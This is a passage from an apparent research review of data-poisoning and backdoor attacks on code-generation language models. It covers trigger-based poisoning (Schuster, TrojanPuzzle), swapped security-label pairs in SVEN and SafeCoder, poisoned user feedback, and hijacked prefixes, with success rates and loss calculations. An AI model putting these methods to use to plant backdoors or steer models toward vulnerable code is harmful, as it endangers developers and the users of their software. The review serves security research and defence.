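In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked two autocompletion systems for Python. This is the encryption experiment that Tran and colleagues cite, and it appeared at a conference in 2021. One system used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million weights. The other was Pythia, an older kind of neural network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Schuster and colleagues trained both on 2,800 popular GitHub projects.

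The researchers chose three mistakes for the systems to suggest. The first was using ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of text separately, so identical blocks remain recognisable. The second was using SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was using too few repetitions when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

The researchers made the poison by adding a line with the insecure choice to real source files. They measured the amount of poison by number of files rather than as a share of the training data. Most attacks used 800 files with the insecure choice, and many added other files to keep the model accurate on related code.

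The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the insecure choice as its top suggestion before and after data poisoning. The general attack was meant to affect every programmer, while the targeted attack was meant to affect only those on one project.

| Insecure choice | General attack | Targeted attack, chosen project | Targeted attack, other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
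| SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Too few repetitions | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |

A model's top suggestion can have a low probability, as long as every alternative is less likely. After the general attack, GPT-2 gave the insecure number of repetitions an average probability of only 24.5%, yet it was the top suggestion in 77.4% of cases.

Pythia was harder to poison. The attack raised the share of cases in which SSLv3 was its top suggestion from zero to 39.5%, but ECB almost never became the top suggestion. Pythia had assigned both choices a probability of about zero before the attack, so a low initial probability makes poisoning harder but doesn't always prevent it.

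For the targeted attack, Schuster and colleagues used text that recurs across one project's files, such as a copyright notice or the name of an internal module. They combined files where the insecure choice followed this text with files where the secure choice appeared without it. The model learned to make the insecure choice mainly when the text was present. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer, because the victim's own files already contain the trigger. Tran and colleagues later used formatting style as the trigger for the same reason.

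As the table shows, the targeted attack also affected other projects. Targeting was much more precise when the attacker could fine-tune the finished model, which Schuster and colleagues call model poisoning. After this attack, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 73.6% of cases in the chosen projects and in 0.3% elsewhere. In one case study, the average probability of SSLv3 outside the chosen project fell from 12.4% to 0.7%, although this figure comes from only four files. Someone testing the model on other code might have concluded that it had become more secure.

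The poison had almost no effect on the model's overall accuracy. After data poisoning, GPT-2's five best suggestions included the correct answer in 92.6% to 92.9% of cases, compared with 92.7% before. Accuracy fell more on code related to the target. Averaged over the attacks, the rate of correct top suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for other features of the same SSL library, and from 60% to 50% for the encryption library.

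### Poison outside executable code

In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to longer pieces of code and to models closer to those SVEN was built for. They poisoned two CodeGen models, one with 350 million parameters and one with 2.7 billion. The larger model is from the same family and the same size as SVEN's main test model, but it had no security training.

*TrojanPuzzle: Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* compares three attacks. The plain attack, which follows Schuster and colleagues, puts the insecure code in the file as normal code, where a static analyser could find it. COVERT puts it in comments and documentation, which analysers usually skip because that text doesn't affect how the program runs. A language model trains on all the text in a file, so it can learn a pattern from a comment and later reproduce it as code. TrojanPuzzle also leaves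 out part of the insecure code, and the poisoned model learns to fill in the missing part from the programmer's own file.

The four targets were cross-site scripting (CWE-79), SQL injection (CWE-89), path traversal (CWE-22) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502). Path traversal can let a visitor read files outside the intended folder, and unsafe deserialisation can run an attacker's code when a program loads untrusted data. For each target, Aghakhani and colleagues added 160 poisoned files, made from ten original files, to the fine-tuning data. They tested each model on 40 unseen prompts and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended flaw. The table gives the average over the four targets and three passes through the training data.

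| Model size | Training files | Poison share | Plain attack | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 80,000 | 0.2% | 41.9% | 41.3% | 20.4% |
| 350 million | 160,000 | 0.1% | 36.3% | 34.8% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 80,000 | 0.2% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 18.5% |

The 41.9% rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions was insecure, not the share of generated code that was vulnerable. Before the attack, the small model already wrote the path traversal flaw within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the relevant prompts and the SQL injection flaw for 2.5%, but never the other two. These rates average less than 4% across the four flaws, so the poison accounts for most of the measured success.

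COVERT worked about as well as the plain attack, which suggests that the models barely distinguished code from comments when learning the pattern. Hiding part of the insecure code roughly halved the success rate. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later attack, CodeBreaker, produced poison that can evade detection by both static analysers and language models.

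Results varied widely by target. Path traversal reached 80% for both the plain attack and COVERT, while cross-site scripting was the hardest target. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difference to how rare the insecure code is in normal programs. The code they used for cross-site scripting appeared seven times in 18,310 GitHub projects, compared with 504 times for path traversal. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a very unlikely token needs a much larger push.

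Longer training did not help the attacker. For path traversal, the plain attack's success rate fell from over 70% after two passes through the data to 45% after ten. Aghakhani and colleagues call this surprising because they had expected the model to fit the poison more closely over time, as image classifiers do.

The attacks did little to reduce the models' general ability. With 50 attempts per problem, the poisoned 2.7-billion-parameter models solved over 34% of HumanEval problems, compared with 31.7% for the same model fine-tuned on clean data. The smaller model lost some ability, solving 14.6% when poisoned and 17.7% when fine-tuned on clean data.

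### Are pretrained models easier to poison?

The experiments so far concern code completion. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, studied models that turn an English description into a short piece of Python. They poisoned a small share of the training examples, without a trigger, by keeping the description and replacing the secure code with an insecure version that does the same job.

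The researchers attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two models pretrained on large amounts of code, and Seq2Seq, an older kind of model with no pretraining. The poisoned examples covered 24 types of vulnerability in three groups: mishandled input, insecure configuration and poor data protection. Each attack used examples from one group. The generated code was often too short for a static analyser, so the researchers checked it by hand.

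With 20 poisoned examples, or 2.9% of the data, the attack success rate was 12–33% for CodeBERT, 33–41% for CodeT5+ and 6–9% for Seq2Seq. None of the models produced vulnerable code before poisoning. With 40 poisoned examples, or about 5.8% of the data, the highest rate was 81%. Each group had 33 or 34 test descriptions, so a single answer changes the rate by about three percentage points.

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are more susceptible to poisoning, and suggest that pretraining both improves the code they generate and makes them easier to poison. The results are consistent with this, but only one of the models compared was not pretrained, and it also had a different architecture. That model was poor at writing code in general, especially complex code, which may also be why it failed to reproduce the vulnerabilities. A fair test would train the same architecture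 with and without pretraining.

The poisoning was difficult to notice in the pretrained models because it changed the similarity between their output and the reference answers by only about 0.6% on average. Attacks that introduced data protection flaws had the highest average success rate, 28.5%, compared with 18.9% for attacks that introduced input-handling flaws. An attacker can often create a data protection flaw by changing one function name or number, as with the short RSA key, while input-handling flaws usually involve longer code.

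### A general description of these attacks

In 2025, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology proposed a common description for attacks of this kind. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, define an attack by a trigger and a mapping. The trigger is a pattern that already occurs in the code of the people the attacker wants to reach. The mapping $M$ turns one token of the trigger, $t_o$, into a token that the insecure code needs, $t_b$:

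$$M(t_o) = t_b$$

The targeted attack by Schuster and colleagues uses only a trigger. The poisoned files contain the insecure code in full, and the model learns that this code comes after a certain pattern. TrojanPuzzle adds the simplest mapping, $M(t) = t$, in which the model copies a token from the programmer's file into the insecure code. This works only if the trigger and the insecure code share a token.

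Rubel and colleagues removed that restriction by teaching the model a mapping between different tokens. An attacker can then combine any trigger with any vulnerability, and the complete insecure code still never appears in the training data. In another version, which they describe as harder to implement, the attacker can choose which insecure code to request after the model is deployed.

This description shows that a model can learn a rule for producing insecure code without training on a complete example. Knowing which insecure functions an attacker might want is not enough to defend against this if poisoned files can leave out their names. Defenders also can't assume that the next attack will use the same triggers as earlier ones.

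The attacker needs to know something about the intended victims' code. Rubel and colleagues assume that the attacker can read this code or guess a line in it, such as a licence notice that names a company. That is easy for open-source projects but less certain for private ones.

### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

Most of these studies report the amount of poison as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that share, large models would be harder to attack, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to add proportionally more poisoned files.

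In the largest test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They generally gave the larger models proportionally more data. To each model's training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

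The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 for every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 a success, and with 250 or more documents the rise exceeded 200 for every model size.

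The result also held for other behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the Llama model's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

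The study did not test code vulnerabilities. Anthropic, the AI company that ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors in code, and notes that earlier studies found such behaviour harder to produce than gibberish. The study used gibberish partly because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas they can measure vulnerable code reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

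Aghakhani and colleagues provide more direct evidence for code. Doubling the training data while keeping the same 160 poisoned files halved the poison's share, but the average success rate fell only from 41.9% to 36.3% for the plain attack and hardly changed for TrojanPuzzle. When they tripled the data to 240,000 files for path traversal, the plain attack's highest success rate was 77.5%, compared with 80% on the original amount of data. These results suggest that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share of the data, but they cover only a threefold range of data sizes and one small model.

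Cotroneo and colleagues increased the number of poisoned examples from 5 to 40 in a dataset of fixed size. The share of poisoned examples rose with the number, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

A simple calculation suggests when a fixed number would be enough. Suppose the training data contains $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones for the same context, and nothing in the context distinguishes them. The poisoned examples all continue with the insecure code and the clean ones all continue with the secure code. The loss is lowest when the model gives the insecure code a probability of

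$$p = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

Clean files that don't contain this context do not affect the result. If the attacker uses a phrase that appears nowhere else, $n_c$ is zero however large the dataset grows. That fits the pretraining results of Souly and colleagues. In their experiments on harmful requests, the added clean data also consisted of harmless requests, which did not directly compete with the poisoned examples.

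Plain poisoning of a common context is different, because a larger dataset will usually contain more secure examples of it. In the data that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, the secure function for path traversal appeared in 88 of roughly 230,000 files. At that rate, a dataset of 80,000 files would contain about 30 such files, and a dataset of 240,000 would contain about 90. With 160 poisoned files, the formula gives an 84% probability of an insecure answer for the smaller dataset and 64% for the larger one. A test that checks whether at least one of ten answers is insecure would hardly detect this drop.

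With ten million files, there would be about 3,800 secure examples alongside the same 160 poisoned ones, and the probability would fall to about 4%. Real models do not follow the formula exactly, because they generalise between similar contexts and rarely reach the lowest possible loss. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect that a backdoor with a rare trigger needs a roughly constant number of examples, while plain poisoning of common code may need more as the dataset grows. None of these studies tested that difference for code vulnerabilities at the scale of a modern pretraining dataset.

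### What recent studies add

The choice of which examples to poison can also matter. In 2026, Lee and colleagues published a method for choosing the files in which a trigger will have the most influence. They poisoned models for three tasks: deciding whether code contains a defect, deciding whether two programs do the same thing, and repairing faulty code.

At a poison share of 0.1%, their method achieved success rates of 70.7% and 73.9% for two triggers in defect detection. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's preferred answer in about 56% of cases, so the method added 14.0 and 18.1 percentage points. Choosing files at random added only 3.9 and 2.4. For another trigger, which renames parts of the program, the success rate was 92.8%. Performance on normal inputs stayed within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

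Code repair is the closest of the three tasks to code generation. The selected files worked better than random ones in all fifteen settings that Lee and colleagues tried. However, the attack aimed to make the model output one fixed patch, so the study did not measure whether a model would write a suitable vulnerability for each new program. The results suggest that experiments with randomly chosen poison may underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

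Another 2026 study, *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues), attacked recent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. It tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on code generation, multiple-choice questions about code and predicting a program's output. The attack reached an average success rate of up to 99.34%, but it altered the prompt, not the training data or weights, so the result is not evidence about data poisoning.

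Schuster, Aghakhani, Cotroneo and their colleagues all measured success rates for vulnerable code on models released in 2023 or earlier. Newer models still learn to predict tokens from large collections of text, so the basic mechanism probably still applies, but the rates may differ considerably. Anthropic points out that attackers must first get their material into the training data, and that a backdoor must then survive the later stages of training.

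### Why the results may not carry over to secure-tuned models

In 2023, He and Vechev gave CodeGen-2.7B security training, and Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned a CodeGen model of the same size. Neither group combined the two, so their experiments do not show whether a security-trained model is easier or harder to poison than the original model.

Security training before the poisoning could help. Suppose it had lowered the probability of the 1024-bit key from 5% to 0.5%. The same increase in the score would bring the probability to about 22% instead of 74%. But the increase might be larger, since training raises a token's score more when its probability is low, and an attacker could add more examples.

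The benefit may also be limited to the code that the security pairs cover. SafeCoder gave little or no protection against most types of flaw outside its training data, so a poisoned model might still write those. As with ProSec, a backdoor could also make the model write a flaw that the training data covers if the backdoor's trigger never appears in the security examples.

The order of training also matters. Security training might weaken poison already in the base model, while poison in a later round of fine-tuning could undo what the model learned from security training. In most of these experiments, the models learned from every token in a poisoned file, but SVEN and SafeCoder apply their security losses only to the marked tokens. A success rate for 160 poisoned files among 80,000 is therefore a poor guide to what the same number of poisoned security pairs would do in a set of 1,268.

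## What happens if the security training data is poisoned?

If someone swaps the labels of a security pair, SVEN and SafeCoder will train the model to prefer the vulnerable version. Searches of the literature found no experiments on poisoning the training data of SVEN, SafeCoder or later methods of the same kind, so the number of swapped pairs needed to do real damage is unknown. For now, the best evidence comes from the loss formulas and a few related experiments.

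Several publications discuss the risk of poisoning without testing it. Tessa and colleagues describe data poisoning as a way to compromise a model's security training so that it fails only on a specific input. *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2024) calls poisoning a major concern when training models for secure code and proposes safeguards. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on language models and code security, covers poisoning attacks on ordinary code models, including the one by Schuster and colleagues.

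### A swapped pair in SafeCoder

In the earlier RSA pair, the secure program generates a 2048-bit key and the vulnerable one a 1024-bit key. If an attacker swaps the labels without changing the instruction or either program, SafeCoder will train the model toward 1024-bit keys and away from 2048-bit ones.

Suppose the model is well into its security training and gives 2048 a probability of 0.9 and 1024 a probability of 0.05. With the correct labels, the two security losses add up to

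$$-\ln 0.9 - \ln(1 - 0.05) \approx 0.105 + 0.051 \approx 0.16$$

With the labels swapped, they add up to

$$-\ln 0.05 - \ln(1 - 0.9) \approx 2.996 + 2.303 \approx 5.30$$

The correct pair changes the model little, because the model already gives nearly the right answer. The swapped pair has a high loss, which training can reduce only by making 1024 more likely and 2048 less likely.

The slope of the loss shows how hard each pair pushes. For the part of the loss that encourages a token, the slope is the same as in ordinary training. For the part that discourages a token $u$, the slope with respect to the score of token $i$ is

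$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\big[-\log(1-p_u)\big] = \begin{cases} p_u & \text{if } i = u \\[4pt] -\dfrac{p_u\, p_i}{1-p_u} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding the two parts gives the figures below. The last column shows ordinary training on the 1024-bit program alone, for comparison.

| | Correct pair | Swapped pair | Vulnerable program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.16 | 5.30 | 3.00 |
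| Push on the score of 2048 | Up 0.15 | Down 1.80 | Down 0.90 |
| Push on the score of 1024 | Down 0.10 | Up 1.40 | Up 0.95 |

At these probabilities, it would take 12 to 14 correct pairs to cancel the push from one swapped pair. A swapped pair also pushes the model harder than a vulnerable program alone, because SafeCoder trains the model away from the secure version as well as towards the vulnerable one. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, like Cotroneo and colleagues, uses vulnerable programs alone as poison, which corresponds to one half of a swapped pair.

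Swapped pairs don't have this advantage at the start of training. If the model initially gives 1024 a probability of 0.8 and 2048 a probability of 0.2, the correct pair has a loss of 3.22 and the swapped pair only 0.45, and the correct pair pushes the model four times as hard. A few swapped pairs would therefore do little at first to stop the model from learning to write secure code, but they would pull it back more strongly as it approached always doing so.

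SafeCoder's losses lead to the same balance as ordinary poisoning. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pairs for one kind of code have swapped labels, with nothing to distinguish them, and that the secure and vulnerable tokens take up all the probability between them. If $s$ is the probability of the secure token, the average loss is

$$L(s) = -2\big[(1-q)\ln s + q \ln(1-s)\big]$$

This is lowest when $s = 1 - q$. With a tenth of the labels swapped, the model would learn to write the secure token with 90% probability. With half of them swapped, the secure and insecure tokens would be equally likely.

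In practice, training may stop before it reaches this balance, since He and colleagues trained most of their models for only two passes through the data. They also computed each update from 16 examples and capped its size. The cap limits how far one bad pair can move the model in a single step, but it also shrinks the contributions of the other 15 examples.

The 2024 attack on quantised models provides some evidence about the extreme case, where every label is swapped, because it reversed SafeCoder's objective, which amounts to the same thing. The result confirms that swapped labels push a model towards insecure code, but the attackers controlled the whole training run, so it does not show what ten bad pairs among hundreds of good ones would do.

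### A swapped pair in SVEN

In SVEN's cross-site scripting example, suppose that the first token of the `markupsafe.escape` call has a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.05 with the vulnerable one. With the correct label, the contrastive loss for that token is

$$-\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.05} \approx 0.08$$

If the program carries the label "vulnerable" instead, the two probabilities change places in the formula:

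$$-\ln\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.6} \approx 2.56$$

To reduce this loss, training must make the escape call more likely with the vulnerable prefix, less likely with the secure prefix, or both. The first change makes the vulnerable prefix less harmful, which does not matter to someone who uses only the secure prefix, but the second damages the protection that the secure prefix provides. For CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev multiplied the contrastive loss by four, so a swapped label would count heavily in the total loss.

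The other losses depend on SVEN's masks, which mark only the changed characters in a program labelled secure. This fix removed no characters, so if SVEN applied its masks according to the swapped labels, the program without the escape call would have no marked tokens. The language modelling loss would then not train the secure prefix to write the flaw, and the KL loss would cover the whole program, keeping the secure prefix close to the base model's behaviour. The contrastive loss on the program with the escape call would still train the secure prefix to avoid that call.

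When a fix replaces code, such as by changing a key length, both the vulnerable and the secure program have marked tokens. If the pair is swapped, the language modelling loss trains the secure prefix directly on the vulnerable choice. These swapped pairs should do more harm than swapped pairs whose fix only adds a check. This follows from SVEN's design, but no published test has compared the two.

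### Ten bad pairs in a small dataset

Swapping ten of SVEN's 720 training pairs would corrupt 1.4% of the set. An attacker targeting one kind of flaw could choose all ten from that class, where they would make up a much larger share.

| Training pairs in SVEN | Number of pairs | Share if ten have swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| All nine CWEs | 720 | 1.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 184 | 5.4% |
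| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 95 | 10.5% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 51 | 19.6% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 45 | 22.2% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 38 | 26.3% |

An attacker who could add pairs but not alter existing ones would have slightly less influence, controlling 10 of 48 integer overflow pairs (21%). Some groups are even smaller, such as command injection in C or C++, which has only four pairs before the split into training and validation data.

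These shares are arithmetic, but predicting how a poisoned model would behave from them requires inference. If all the integer overflow pairs looked alike to the model, the balance formula predicts that it would choose the vulnerable token about 26% of the time. But the pairs come from different programs, and the model may learn to write safe code from some and unsafe code from others. It may also apply what it learned about one CWE to another, in either direction.

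Percentages can also mislead. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, ten swapped pairs might do about as much damage in a set of 10,000 as in a set of 720. However, the clean data added in those experiments did not contradict the poison, whereas 28 correct integer overflow pairs would directly contradict the ten swapped ones. The ratio of swapped to correct pairs for similar code therefore probably matters more than the size of the rest of the dataset.

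A careful attacker could succeed even at that ratio. If all the swapped pairs contained a feature that the correct pairs lacked, the model could fit both groups at once, which would create a backdoor. It is unknown whether ten or fifty such pairs would be enough to do this in a secure-tuned model.

Larger datasets would help only if the new pairs covered the rare classes. Li and colleagues note that it is hard to collect enough examples for each CWE, which is one reason they used generated code. The version of Secure-Instruct that trains only on secure programs also has no pairs to swap. An attacker could still label a vulnerable program as secure, but the model would learn from it with only the ordinary loss and would not also be trained against the secure version.

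### How SafeCoder could copy a bad example

SafeCoder oversamples every rare class to bring it up to 20 or 40 examples after CodeQL has checked the pairs, so it would copy a bad pair that CodeQL missed along with the good ones. Because He and colleagues did not test this, it is an inference from their procedure.

Four classes in the combined data have only one example each: CWE-116 (escaping output) in JavaScript, CWE-295 (checking certificates) in Python, CWE-326 (weak encryption) in Java, and CWE-732 in C/C++. If one of these examples is in the training portion and has swapped labels, the model would have no correct example of that flaw in that language to learn from. The smaller code models would train on 20 copies of the mislabeled example in each of two passes, or 40 in total. The general-purpose models would train on 80 copies, and CodeLlama-7B, which He and colleagues trained for five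 passes, would train on 100.

If the attacker instead added a false pair beside the genuine one, SafeCoder would copy both at random, and each would appear about ten times per pass in a class of 20. Copying doesn't change the expected balance within a class, but it gives the whole class more weight in training. The combined data already has 225 Python pairs on SQL injection, so a false pair added there would get no extra copies and would be outnumbered 225 to 1 by correct pairs.

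Oversampling made StarCoder-1B more secure, with little further gain beyond about 20 examples per class, which is indirect evidence that the copies have an effect. If repeating correct examples improves security, repeating incorrect ones could plausibly reduce it. However, copies are less varied than new examples, and a model may memorise a program it sees 40 times without generalising from it.

### What happened when SVEN used uncurated data

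The closest experiment to poisoning SVEN's own training data involved accidental errors. He and Vechev trained a version of SVEN on all 15,207 pairs of programs that the commits in their three source datasets had changed. This set included all 803 pairs they had selected by hand, which made up only about 5% of it. They kept the same training settings, and training took about 19 times as long.

The model trained on the uncurated data was worse than the standard version of SVEN at writing both secure code and code that worked. He and Vechev concluded that quality should take priority over quantity for this task. Their experiment shows that the content of the pairs affects a secure-tuned model, and that the secure pairs in a dataset don't automatically outweigh the poor ones.

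Evidence from accidental errors is only a weak guide to the effects of deliberate poisoning. Most of the errors described do not reverse a label. The renamed directory, for instance, teaches the model to prefer one name over another, which has no consistent effect on security. An attacker's swapped labels would all push the model towards vulnerable code, and the attacker could concentrate them on a single flaw. Ten deliberate swaps might therefore make the model more prone to that flaw than hundreds of accidental errors spread across nine CWEs would.

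Tran and colleagues offer some support for this from ordinary code models. They found that real vulnerable code from public projects was inefficient as poison because the programs did such different things.

In other respects the uncurated data may exaggerate the danger. It contained thousands of poor pairs, far more than an attacker could expect to insert unnoticed. The training settings suited the small dataset and may have been wrong for one 19 times as large, so some of the loss in quality may not have come from bad labels. The model also became worse at writing working code, which users would notice. But an attack that swaps labels could avoid this side effect, because both programs in a swapped pair can work, as the two RSA programs do.

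### Poisoned preferences

Newer methods, such as ProSec and *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), often train a model on preferences between two answers. The second paper trains in two stages. The model first learns to explain the possible security problem and then write secure code. It then learns to prefer the secure code over an insecure version, with training focused on the parts of the code that account for the preference. A pair that presents insecure code as secure could affect both stages, teaching the model to write the insecure code and then to prefer it.

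Swapping the answers in a preference pair has much the same effect as swapping labels in SafeCoder. Suppose the fixed code currently scores 2 higher than the vulnerable code and the margin $\gamma$ in ProSec's loss is 0.5. The loss is

$$-\ln \sigma(2 - 0.5) \approx 0.20$$

for a correct pair and

$$-\ln \sigma(-2 - 0.5) \approx 2.58$$

for a swapped one. The swapped pair pushes about five times as hard, with a strength of 0.92 compared with 0.18. This kind of loss has a built-in limit, because the strength can never exceed 1 before the scaling for answer length.

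An attacker may be able to influence the preferences a model is trained on without access to any dataset. Companies that run chatbots collect upvotes and downvotes from users and sometimes train on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user and can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give a harmful answer only some of the time, then upvotes the harmful answers. Because the model writes every answer, this attacker has less control than someone who can edit a set of security pairs.

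The researchers simulated the feedback instead of attacking a real service. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a general-purpose model without security training, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

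The researchers tested only one coding flaw, in which a Python program turns off certificate checking when it connects to a sensitive online service. Without that check, an attacker on the network can impersonate the service and read or change the data. After the poisoned training, the model chose the insecure program more often, on 53% of questions that offered one secure and one insecure answer. When asked to write its own programs, it included the flaw in 60% of them. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

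The 53% figure is close to what random guessing would produce on a question with two answers, so it is weak support for Hillel and colleagues' conclusion that the model systematically prefers the insecure code. The 60% figure for open requests is more worrying, because programmers ask for code far more often than they choose between two finished programs. The two figures come from different training settings, with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data for the open requests, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which task is easier to attack.

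False facts were harder to plant than insecure code. With the same amount of poison, the model chose invented facts on two-answer questions but gave its original answers when it responded freely. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its free responses gave the false answer. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts its knowledge. Turning off certificate checks is a common shortcut in public code, so this fits the results on ordinary poisoning, where common mistakes were easier to induce than rare ones.

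In a test with false financial news, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time with 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, compared with 34% for a model trained without any poison. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the clean feedback being about other subjects, so none of it contradicted the poison. Security preference data would resist poisoning better where it included correct pairs for the same flaw. But SafeCoder's data has only one Python example for CWE-295, the class that includes missing certificate checks, so it could offer little protection even for that flaw.

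ProSec learns from pairs of answers, whereas KTO learns from single ratings. Hillel and colleagues repeated their attack with DPO, a widely used method that also learns from pairs, but only on invented facts. They report an effect of 11% on two-answer questions and 5% in free responses. With KTO, the same kind of attack had raised the rate on two-answer questions from 5% to as much as 65%. The researchers describe the effects as comparable, but the figures suggest that DPO was considerably harder to poison this way. An attacker who can edit the pairs directly might do better. When the researchers inserted false facts directly into the KTO training data, the model chose them in 97% of two-answer questions.

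SVEN itself could also be a source of mislabelled data. *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* proposes using SVEN's two prefixes to generate secure and vulnerable programs, then training on these as labelled examples. Each program's label would depend on which prefix produced it, so an attacker who swapped the two prefix files could mislabel all the generated programs without altering a dataset, unless a later check caught the error.

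## What is prefix hijacking, and what can a tampered prefix do?

The most direct evidence of what prefix hijacking can do comes from SVEN's own vulnerable prefix. In He and Vechev's tests, CodeGen-2.7B wrote secure code 92.3% of the time with the secure prefix, 59.1% with no prefix and 36.8% with the vulnerable prefix. An attacker who swaps the secure prefix for the vulnerable one can therefore leave a user worse off than with no security training. The evidence on subtler tampering is weaker and comes mostly from language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

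### Three ways to hijack a prefix

The simplest attack is to load the vulnerable prefix in place of the secure one. SVEN's two prefixes contain the same number of vectors in the same format, so software that accepts one should accept the other. He and Vechev published their code, models and data, and training a new pair of prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B took them about an hour. The attacker needs a prefix for the right base model, because the vectors must have the same shape as that model's hidden states. Tessa and colleagues' label "training-time" fits this swap only loosely, in that someone had to train the vulnerable prefix first.

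An attacker can also poison the security pairs that an honest publisher uses to train the prefix, without touching the finished file. If the secure and vulnerable versions in the pairs are swapped, training pushes the secure prefix towards vulnerable code. Because the base model's weights stay frozen, all the damage is in the prefix, and a user who detaches it gets the original base model back.

A more careful attacker would train a prefix that works like the secure one until a trigger appears. The attacker could publish this prefix or plant pairs in someone else's dataset so that the trigger appears with the vulnerable code.

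Hostile text in a prompt is a different threat from prefix hijacking, because it changes no files and influences the model only while the model is reading it. Harmful custom instructions are also different. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who writes the standing instructions for a coding assistant but has no control over its training data, training process or weights.

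### What the vulnerable prefix did to CodeGen

He and Vechev tested the vulnerable prefix on the same 18 tasks as the secure one. The table gives the security rate for each type of flaw, averaged over its two test tasks. The rates are calculated from the numbers of valid and secure programs that He and Vechev reported for each task.

| Flaw | Test language | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
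|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Python | 81% | 100% | 1% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Python | 78% | 95% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Python | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | Python | 15% | 97% | 5% |
| Null pointer use (CWE-476) | C | 15% | 70% | 2% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | C | 81% | 100% | 59% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | C | 67% | 89% | 69% |
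| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | C | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| Use of memory after its release (CWE-416) | C | 96% | 90% | 90% |

The overall figure of 36.8% combines very different results for Python and C. On the eight Python tasks, replacing the secure prefix with the vulnerable one lowered the average security rate from 98% to 6%. On the ten C tasks, it lowered the rate from 88% to 61%, only slightly below the 67% the model reached with no prefix. In one integer overflow task, the vulnerable prefix raised the rate from 58% to 73%.

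The difference may come more from the kind of flaw than from the language. All four Python flaws involve untrusted input, and the model can usually choose between two familiar ways of handling it. The C flaws depend more on the rest of the program. Their training examples were also longer, averaging between 112 and 199 lines, compared with between 18 and 59 for the four flaws tested in Python, so they may have given a weaker signal about what matters for security.

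A prefix can cause the base model to consistently make a mistake that it rarely makes otherwise. In one SQL task, the model had to store a user's message in a database. Without a prefix, an average of 11.1 out of 11.5 valid programs were secure. With the vulnerable prefix, an average of 15.6 programs were valid, and none were secure.

The flawed code can look quite careful. One task asked for the value at a position in a list of three numbers, provided that the position was within bounds. With the vulnerable prefix, the model often wrote this check:

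```c
if (i < 3) return id_sequence[i];
```

The line checks for positions that are too high but not for negative ones, so the program can read memory outside the list. The base model often made the same mistake. With the secure prefix, the model almost always checked that `i` was at least zero as well.

The vulnerable prefix had similar effects on the other two sizes of CodeGen, lowering the security rate by 23.5 percentage points in the 350-million-weight model and by 25.3 points in the 6.1-billion-weight model. He and Vechev also trained prefixes for two other code models, InCoder and SantaCoder, and report that SVEN controlled security in both.

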